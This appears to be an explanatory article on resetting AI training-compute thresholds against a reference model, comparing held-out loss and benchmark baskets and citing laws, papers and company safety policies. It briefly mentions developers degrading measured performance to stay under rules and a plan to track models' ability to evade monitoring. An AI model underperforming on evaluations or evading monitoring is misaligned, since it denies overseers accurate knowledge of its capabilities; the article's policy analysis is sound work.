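# Defining when an AI model matches a reference model for a compute threshold

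## What it means to tie a compute threshold to a reference model

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which an AI model falls under a legal rule. Several governments have written such thresholds into law as fixed numbers. But training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the class of models its drafters had in mind. One remedy is to name a reference model, whose capability marks the intended line, and periodically reset the threshold to the amount of computation then needed to match it. How strict the rule is depends on what "match" means.

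### Training compute and the laws that use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips one week.

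A common way to estimate a language model's training compute is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) active at each step and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic applied this shortcut to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with about 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. The result is 9.7×10^24 FLOP.

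That is just under the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. American measures use a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it on entering office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. California's SB 53 (2025; text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation) defines a "frontier model" by the same 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as largely similar to the Californian law. The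 lower European threshold covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

Training compute is an indirect measure of danger. According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute correlates with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer study. The reasons for using it are mostly practical. A developer can calculate it before training from the planned size of the model and its data, and a cloud provider can check it from hardware use without seeing the model. Large runs are also too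 expensive for most small firms and universities, which keeps them below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

### Why a fixed number drifts

Better model designs, better training procedures and better-chosen data let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent credible interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take 10^25 a year later. A law that kept its threshold at 10^26 would then exempt models as capable as the ones its drafters meant to cover.

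Ho acknowledges that the estimate is very uncertain, because developers often do not publish their training compute, benchmarks become too easy before anyone can trace a long trend on them, and some laboratories have better methods than others at any given moment. This uncertainty counts against writing a fixed rate of decline into the law, which would be the simplest repair. Over two years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 2.5×10^24 at the slowest rate in Ho's interval, 10^23 at the central estimate, and 4×10^21 at the fastest rate. A legislature would have to guess which rate to use, even though the highest of these thresholds is more than six hundred times the lowest. Comparing new models with a named reference model avoids that guess by relying on measurement.

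Existing laws provide for revising compute thresholds but give little guidance on how to calculate the new number. Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year from 2027, so that the definition of a frontier model keeps applying to models at the frontier. These aims can conflict, because following the frontier means raising the threshold as developers use more compute, while tracking a fixed level of capability means lowering it as methods improve. Heim and Koessler list several reasons to raise the threshold, or at least to lower it slowly: models above it may prove harmless, society may get better at coping with them, and cheap training may bring many start-ups and academics into scope. A regulator that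 ties its threshold to a fixed reference model has chosen to hold capability constant, and would have to address those considerations by changing the reference model.

### The design step by step

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a reference model, R, whose capability marks the point at which the rule should begin to apply.
2. Choose a measure on which to compare other models with R. The main candidates are held-out loss (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training), the combined score on a basket of benchmarks, and the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm.
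3. Find the least training compute at which current methods produce a model that matches R on that measure.
4. Make that amount the new threshold, and repeat the exercise at intervals.

With C for training compute and T(t) for the threshold at time t, the steps amount to this formula:

T(t) = the least C such that the best method at time t, given C, satisfies the matching rule against R.

The method that produced R is still available, so T(t) cannot exceed the compute used to produce R, provided the rule counts R as a match for itself. If R's developer trained it wastefully, T(t) starts below that amount. Because old methods remain available as new ones are found, T(t) can only stay level or fall while everything else in the formula stays the same.

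Nobody can try every method at every scale, so any actual value of T(t) is an estimate. One approach is to find the model that has reached R's level with the least training compute so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for a series of capability levels on a composite benchmark index, and its estimate of 60× per year is just above Ho's interval. This approach gives only an upper bound on T(t), because developers may not have trained the smallest model that would pass. Magic instead trains several models of increasing size with one recipe, fits a curve through their losses, and reads off the compute at which the curve crosses the reference model's loss. That gives a closer figure but requires access to the recipe. For a regulator, "the best method at time t" therefore means the best method it knows about.

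The NanoGPT speedrun, a programmers' contest, applies the same idea on a small scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* explains that entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of web text as quickly as possible. That loss matches the level of a baseline model in the style of OpenAI's early GPT-2 Small. Each new record shows how much less computing time the same result now takes.

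### What a regulator has to fix in advance

The speedrun works because its organisers settled everything except the method beforehand. A regulator would need to settle the reference model, the measure, the matching rule and the test conditions, and each choice can change the threshold by a large factor.

A rule needs to specify the version of its reference model as well as the name. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text and then improve it through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a rule compared new models after post-training with an old base model, they would match it at far lower training compute than if both were compared at the same stage.

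The matching rule determines whether a model's results on the measure count as a match. It includes the margin, and even a small margin can greatly increase the compute required. On a test set of private computer code, Magic's second-largest model had a loss of 0.202 bits per byte, the same to three decimals as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic's largest model had a loss of 0.194 after about ten times as much training compute. If a regulator required a loss 0.004 below the reference to be sure of a match, that two percent margin would raise the compute required about threefold, assuming loss falls in a straight line between Magic's two runs when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

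Test conditions cover the prompts, tools and running time that each model gets. An essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably had the same base model but received extra training in reasoning and more time to think. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1-high scored 77 percent. The essay estimates that the extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A regulator's decision to allow long reasoning in the test can therefore determine whether a model matches the reference model, even when C hardly changes.

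C also needs a counting rule. In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a larger "teacher". The same essay cites DistilBERT, an early case, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the teacher's compute. If the regulator counts only the student's training, a developer could distil the reference model and lower T(t) by a factor of about thirty without getting any better at training such a model from scratch.

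### Calibration and classification

A regulator can use a match with the reference model for calibration, which means resetting the threshold for everyone, or for classification, which means deciding whether one particular model falls under the rule, regardless of its compute. In calibration, once some model has matched the reference with a fifth of the reference's compute, the threshold falls to a fifth of its former value, and every developer compares its planned training run with the new number. The AI Act allows for classification by letting the Commission designate individual models.

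Calibration preserves the main practical advantage of compute thresholds, which is that developers can tell before training whether they will be covered. Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter has to rest on something measurable early in a model's life, which excludes capability tests because they require an existing model. Under calibration, the tests are run on other models and a developer only has to count the operations its training will use, whereas under classification it finds out after training whether it is covered. SB 53 similarly directs the Department of Technology to consider how far developers can tell, before training, whether the definition will cover them.

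Classification and calibration also create different incentives. A developer facing classification gains directly if its model does badly on the test. Under calibration, a model's poor result matters only if that model would have set the new threshold. However, a developer with an unusually efficient training recipe has reason to keep quiet about it, because disclosure would lower the threshold for every developer, including itself.

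However, calibration holds all developers to the standard of the best method. Magic's curve for computer code matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with 48 times less compute. If DeepSeek V4 Pro were the reference, that result would put the threshold at about 2×10^23 FLOP. A university that used that much compute on an ordinary recipe would get a much weaker model than DeepSeek V4 Pro but would still fall under the rule, though classification would exempt it. The essay by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers makes a related objection to threshold updates in general. It argues that periodic updates could deal with progress in pre-training alone, but are likely to be insufficient because reasoning training, distillation and synthetic data add different amounts of capability per operation in different models. This objection is serious if the threshold is used alone, but weaker if it is only a first filter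 before closer study.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the training compute that older methods would have needed to reach a model's performance on a stated measure. Epoch AI expresses it as the gain in efficiency multiplied by the actual training compute. If a new method needs a fifth of the compute for the same score, a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. T(t) is then the actual training compute that the best current method needs to match R's effective compute.

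Even a regulator that sets the threshold in effective compute from the start has to decide which measure to use, because the measure is part of the definition. Heim and Koessler's example is "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". Without "test loss" the figure has no meaning, since a method may greatly reduce the compute needed on one measure but only slightly on another.

Magic's results show how much the efficiency multiple can vary with the test text, even when it is always measured by loss. The same recipe is 48 times more efficient than DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code, 45 times on recent research papers and 127 times on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Within the research papers, the multiple is 21 for mathematics and 120 for computer science. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the reference, these two multiples would set thresholds of roughly 4.6×10^23 and 8×10^22 FLOP.

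Heim and Koessler conclude that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the measure it is based on. They advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, though some companies use it internally to decide when to run safety tests.

### Three thresholds from the same facts

The figures in this example are invented. A reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train. Later, a new method appears, and the regulator works out how much compute the method needs to match the reference model on each of the three measures.

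| Measure | Compute for a match, and so the new threshold | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 5×10^25 FLOP | 2× |
| Benchmark basket | 2×10^25 FLOP | 5× |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 8×10^25 FLOP | 1.25× |

The thresholds differ because the new method helps more on some measures than on others, not because of measurement error or a dispute about the facts. Perhaps its training data resemble benchmark questions and contain little virology. A developer planning a run of 4×10^25 FLOP would fall under the rule if the regulator chose the basket, but not if it chose either of the other measures. A run of 6×10^25 FLOP would also be covered under the loss measure. The highest threshold is four times the lowest, a gap equal to about seven months of progress at Ho's central rate.

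Using all three measures still requires choosing how many a model must match on. The threshold is 2×10^25 if a match on any one is enough, and 8×10^25 if a model must match on all three.

### The "Pause Button" proposal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design close to this one. Its international system, called a Compute Pause Button, could stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of compute. The threshold would act as a ceiling. If it were too low, it would block some developers' training runs, whereas a filter set too low would create needless paperwork for them. If it were too high, it would let through a model that the system is meant to prevent.

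Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using evaluations to calibrate a compute threshold, but not to classify models. They reject evaluations as the primary trigger for a pause because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. They prefer compute because it is objective and allows intervention before the model exists. But they accept that progress in training methods would soon make any fixed ceiling obsolete, so they propose a "low-tech" solution in which an expert panel meets regularly to revise it. The panel would use a broad suite of capability tests, and could adjust the ceiling when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous state of the art.

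The two positions are consistent if general capability and unknown dangers rise together. A suite used for calibration has to measure how much less compute is now needed to reach the same general capability, but it does not have to detect every danger. Under that condition, a ceiling that limits general capability covers unknown dangers as well as known ones. But if a training method made models much better at something hazardous and barely raised their scores on the suite, the ceiling would not change.

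Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the choice of suite to further research. They ask for a substantial safety margin until the science of evaluation improves, but they don't say how large it should be. The margin might have to cover a difference as large as the one in the invented example, where a panel that calibrated on dangerous-capability evaluations would need to divide its result by four to be as strict as one that calibrated on the benchmark basket.

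## Matching on held-out text

Researchers have long used held-out loss to compare training methods, and a simple formula relates it to training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by held-out loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would promise not to cross a limit on loss until its ability to monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. By contrast, a regulator calibrating a compute threshold would use loss only to compare models with the reference model.

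### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. To compute the cross-entropy loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the text:

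L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token i, given the tokens before it), for all N tokens.

A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and at a probability of one quarter the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.39 means a perplexity of 4, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity, the term OpenAI uses, is another name for the loss.

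Loss per token is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers, because their tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) cut it differently. Longer tokens are harder to guess, but there are fewer of them. Bits per byte removes the difference by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = (L × N) / (B × ln 2), where B is the number of bytes.

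Suppose model A splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, while model B splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 2.4. Model B predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 480 nats against 500 for model A, or 0.69 bits per byte against 0.72.

The problem can arise even within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the company's published losses may not correct for the change.

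### Why a regulator might choose loss

Measuring loss requires only one pass through the test text, with no human graders or tools to set up. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, ten million tokens of held-out text would require about 10^18 FLOP, or a ten-millionth of the model's training compute. Each token gives a score on a continuous scale, so loss can reveal small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

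Developers can also measure the loss throughout a training run, and can often predict it before the run begins. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, criticises loss as a basis for limits but considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

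Loss reflects improvements in efficiency, while a count of operations does not. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including models that advanced the frontier. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss them. If their base models predicted text as well as the reference model, a compute threshold tied to loss would fall far enough to include them.

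A low loss is hard to fake unless the developer has trained on the test text, because the model has to give high probabilities to the right tokens. But a developer could easily raise the loss by blending some randomness into the model's probabilities, and a regulated company usually wants its model to look weaker than it is. Calibration reduces this incentive, except for the developer whose model would set the threshold.

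### Converting a loss into compute

For a fixed training method, researchers usually describe the relation between loss and training compute with a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because text is never fully predictable. A depends on the quality of the method, and a controls how quickly more compute closes the gap to the floor. Solving for C gives the compute at which the method reaches the reference model's loss, L_R:

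C = (A / (L_R − E))^(1/a)

This is the new threshold if the method is the best available. Better training methods mainly lower A. With a = 0.15, the power 1/a is about 6.7, so a method that lowers A by a tenth halves the compute needed for a match. The calculation assumes that the old and new methods have the same exponent, which is false if the efficiency gain depends on scale.

The same power makes the threshold very sensitive to the margin in the matching rule. An exponent of 0.15 is realistic, since the formula fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) implies a value close to that if the developer divides compute well between model size and data. Suppose the reference model's loss is 0.10 above the floor. If the rule accepts a loss 0.01 higher, the compute needed for a match falls to (0.10/0.11)^6.7, or 53 percent of what an exact match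 would take. The same margin has a larger effect when the reference model is closer to the floor.

| Reference model's loss above the floor | Compute if the rule accepts a loss 0.01 higher | Compute if the rule requires a loss 0.01 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80× | 1.25× |
| 0.10 | 0.53× | 2.0× |
| 0.05 | 0.30× | 4.4× |

Nobody knows where the floor is. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes this and says that small reductions in loss near the floor could bring large gains in intelligence. When an improvement in loss is converted to compute, the result can depend heavily on the assumed floor. For example, OpenAI's losses fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a later model. With an exponent of 0.15, that improvement equals a 21-fold increase in compute if the floor is 0.50, and a 310-fold increase if the floor is 0.65.

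Magic's method of reading off the crossing point avoids most of this difficulty, as long as the tested models lie on both sides of the reference loss. Within the range of the tested models, curves with quite different floors give almost the same crossing point, but they diverge when extended to much larger or smaller models. The steepness remains, however, and the choice of margin can still double or halve the threshold.

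### Evidence that lower loss goes with greater ability

The conversion is useful only if two models with equal loss have roughly equal ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of data and comparing their results on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small models trained on a lot of data or large ones trained on less. On some tasks, including school mathematics problems and a broad exam called MMLU, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. Loss was a better predictor of when this rise would begin than model size or compute.

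However, Du and colleagues used one body of training text, one tokenizer and one basic design. A regulator has to compare models that share none of these. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They took about 30 public models from many organisations and measured how well each predicted recently collected web text, computer code and mathematics papers. They used bits per character, which, like bits per byte, allows for different tokenizers. They compared the results with average scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each area, scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

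That is strong evidence for the base models of early 2024, but it predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, to train models to reason at length. Two particular models with equal loss can also differ greatly even when the correlation over a wide range of models is high, and a matching rule depends on such pairs.

Pachocki's evidence covers much stronger models. OpenAI measured the losses of its base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. According to the news site overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, GPT-4's was about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss and ability have thus improved together at one company over four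 years. But OpenAI's reinforcement learning also improved over that period, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement in mathematics came from better text prediction.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a safe limit in advance. It matters less for a threshold tied to a reference model, because the regulator can look at what a reference model with a loss of 0.76 does instead of predicting what that loss makes possible. The regulator does need other models with the same loss to have about the same abilities.

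### How fast the measure moves

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. A margin of 0.01 therefore equalled more than five months of progress at the earlier rate but only about three weeks at the later one. If a regulator had written that margin into a rule in 2024, it would have represented a much smaller gap in progress two years later.

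Estimates of the acceleration range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend lines, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) on the Swedish site Techkoll. The article adds that Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text.

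The break may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects one company catching up and is weaker evidence of how quickly the best available method was improving.

The dates alone are not enough to settle this or to set a regulator's compute threshold, because a loss that falls over time may reflect a better method, a larger training run or both. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP in place of dates, and that version is essential for calibrating a threshold.

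### Abilities that develop without a fall in loss

Reinforcement learning has produced the clearest cases of models with similar loss and very different abilities. Developers measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan's article compares the losses of several models with their scores on AECI, a capability index. The Japanese site oaoage reproduces the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The losses in this table are approximate and come from OpenAI's measurements.

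| Model | Loss of the base model | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose a regulator had named o3 as the reference model and accepted any loss within 0.01 of o3's. GPT-4o would have matched it, despite scoring 22 points lower on the index. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, would have been roughly at the limit of the margin, although OpenAI released it two years before o3. If the regulator had named GPT-4.5 instead, with the same margin, o3 would have failed to match it despite scoring 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but different scores (130, 133 and 140), according to oaoage.

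Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, adds to the problem because it does not reduce the model's loss, as OpenAI acknowledges, according to overfeed.news. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable with little change in loss. Their loss then fell sharply in 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a corresponding jump. METR researchers suggest that the lack of effect of reasoning on loss helps explain the 2026 mismatch. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss.

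In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such gains in units of compute. They defined a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to get the same improvement without the technique. If a prompting method raises a model's score from 40 to 50 percent, and a model without the method needs five times the training compute to score 50 percent, the gain is 5×. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5×, and some above 20×. Fine-tuning typically cost less than one percent as much as the original training run.

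A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured. Teaching a model to check its answers to mathematics problems may help as much as a large increase in training compute on a mathematics test, but barely help on a test of factual knowledge. A regulator therefore can't correct a loss-based threshold by dividing it by a standard factor for post-training. Suppose the reference model took 10^26 FLOP and a new post-training technique has a gain of 5× on the abilities that worry the regulator. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP and this technique would match the reference on those abilities. Its base model would still predict text less well than the reference, so the loss-based threshold would stay at 10^26 FLOP and the model would be exempt.

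Loss can also rank base models wrongly when no reinforcement learning is involved. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. The first is right 88 percent of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99 percent. The second is right 80 percent of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80 percent. The first has an average loss of 0.56 and the second 0.50, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the first model's loss. A matching rule based on loss would therefore rank the less accurate model higher.

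Training choices can have a similar effect. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained models to the same loss in different ways and compared them on other tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with equal loss, and models improved when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Du and colleagues found that size made no difference at equal loss, but their models were far from the lowest possible loss, whereas Liu and colleagues used simplified text on which small models could get close to it. For ordinary pretraining, Du and colleagues' result is probably the better guide, and the differences that come from reinforcement learning are a larger practical concern.

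### Choosing the text

A regulator also has to decide which text the models should predict. In Magic's results, switching from mathematics papers to computer science papers would by itself change the threshold almost sixfold. OpenAI's fixed set is code from its own codebase. Code is relevant to a company worried about AI that speeds up AI research, but how well a model predicts code may reveal little about how much it knows about virology.

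OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, and as oaoage explains, one can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. A matching rule has to compare levels, so every model would have to predict the same text, and that text would have to stay secret or be too new for any model to have trained on it. The regulator would also need each model's token probabilities and access to its base model, which many developers never release.

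Even with a common secret text, developers could influence the result. One of Kaplan's objections, in oaoage's summary, is that a company can move its loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the evaluation. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in their training data. A developer that increased this share would probably lower its loss on code, with less effect on other text. If that developer then set the threshold, the regulator would overestimate how much progress had reduced the compute needed for training in general. A mixture of texts would reduce the distortion, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

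Another of Kaplan's objections to limits on loss, also summarised by oaoage, is that companies would turn to reinforcement learning, where progress may be more dangerous. A calibrated compute threshold creates a weaker form of the same incentive. A developer can stay below it by shifting compute from pretraining to post-training, as long as the law does not count post-training compute in full.

### Effective-compute triggers in company policies

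Companies built a similar conversion into their safety policies before any regulator did. They used effective compute to decide when a new model was far enough ahead of the last one to need new dangerous-capability tests. In effect, each company's most recently tested model served as the reference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined effective compute by loss or similar measures and required tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) set its trigger at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

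These multiples correspond to small changes in loss. For a model whose loss is 0.10 above the floor, with an exponent of 0.15, a twofold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 0.010, a fourfold increase by 0.019 and a sixfold increase by 0.024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress, because they expected some gains from later training and tools.

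Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, improved substantially on the company's earlier models without reaching such a trigger. It solved 64 percent of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus, the previous best model, but used less than four times as much effective compute. Anthropic tested it for dangerous capabilities anyway and kept it in the same risk class. The trigger was meant only to flag when a model needed closer examination, and it did not flag an improvement of this size.

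The companies later moved away from loss. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold figure but applied it to performance on automated tests in areas relevant to risk, and added a second trigger for six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Its February 2026 version centres on risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 revision requires evaluations for each new frontier model it plans to release, and for updates with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold figure in February 2025 with regular tests that have alert thresholds, set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level.

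Pachocki's proposal would use loss again, as one of several measurements for setting limits that companies would share. Anthropic has agreed to exchange data with OpenAI, but according to oaoage it intends to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

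## Matching on a basket of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark basket combines scores from several benchmarks into one number. Developers run benchmarks on the finished model, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a basket can measure gains that held-out loss does not show, such as the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

A basket is also easier to apply than loss. A regulator can test a model through its ordinary interface, without access to the base model or its token probabilities. Developers also already run many of the tests to advertise their models.

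One number is a fair summary of a basket of benchmarks only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and there is good evidence that they do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one score and compared it with a measure outside the basket, the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The combined score explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same check.

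### The Joint Research Centre proposal

The most detailed proposal for using a basket in regulation is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It describes a way to decide whether a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that bring it under the AI Act's stricter duties. The study is outside advice and does not represent the Commission's position. The proposed method compares each model with a reference model to classify it, but a regulator could use the same comparison for calibration.

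They suggest six tests.

| Test | Content |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions on many subjects, with ten answer options |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems |
| SWE-Bench-verified (50 problems) | Repairs to real software, which the model makes as an agent |
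| MLE-Bench (the "lite" version) | Machine-learning engineering, also as an agent |

Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that are widely accepted, public and unsaturated, and that widen the range of skills the basket covers. They suggest a rough limit of $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time per test. Their worked example uses only the first four tests, which they ran on 33 models.

Principal component analysis sets the weights. The regulator starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. It standardises each column by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component. If strong models tend to be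 strong on every test, all the weights are positive and the sum can serve as a measure of general capability:

score = the sum of p × (x − m) / s, over all tests

Here x is the model's result on a test, m and s are the average and standard deviation of that test in the table, and p is the test's weight in the first component. With the numbers from the 33 models filled in, and results written as fractions, the formula becomes:

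score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

Here x₁ to x₄ are the results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, in that order. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because its results were the least spread out, so a difference of one percentage point counts for more there. The underlying weights, scaled to add up to one, are almost equal, at 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 0.233 for HumanEval. The first component accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the table.

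### One model through the calculation

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. Its total score is 0.99, so any model with at least that total matches it. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 71.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, 44.9 percent on GPQA-diamond, 60.3 percent on MATH-level-5 and 82.3 percent on HumanEval. Its total is 1.86 + 1.47 + 1.39 + 1.63 − 5.25 = 1.10, or 1.11 with unrounded weights, so it matches GPT-4o.

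| Test | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Effect on Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 71.4% | −0.055 |
| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 44.9% | +0.033 |
| MATH-level-5 | 47.6% | 60.3% | +0.292 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 82.3% | −0.156 |
| Total | | | +0.114 |

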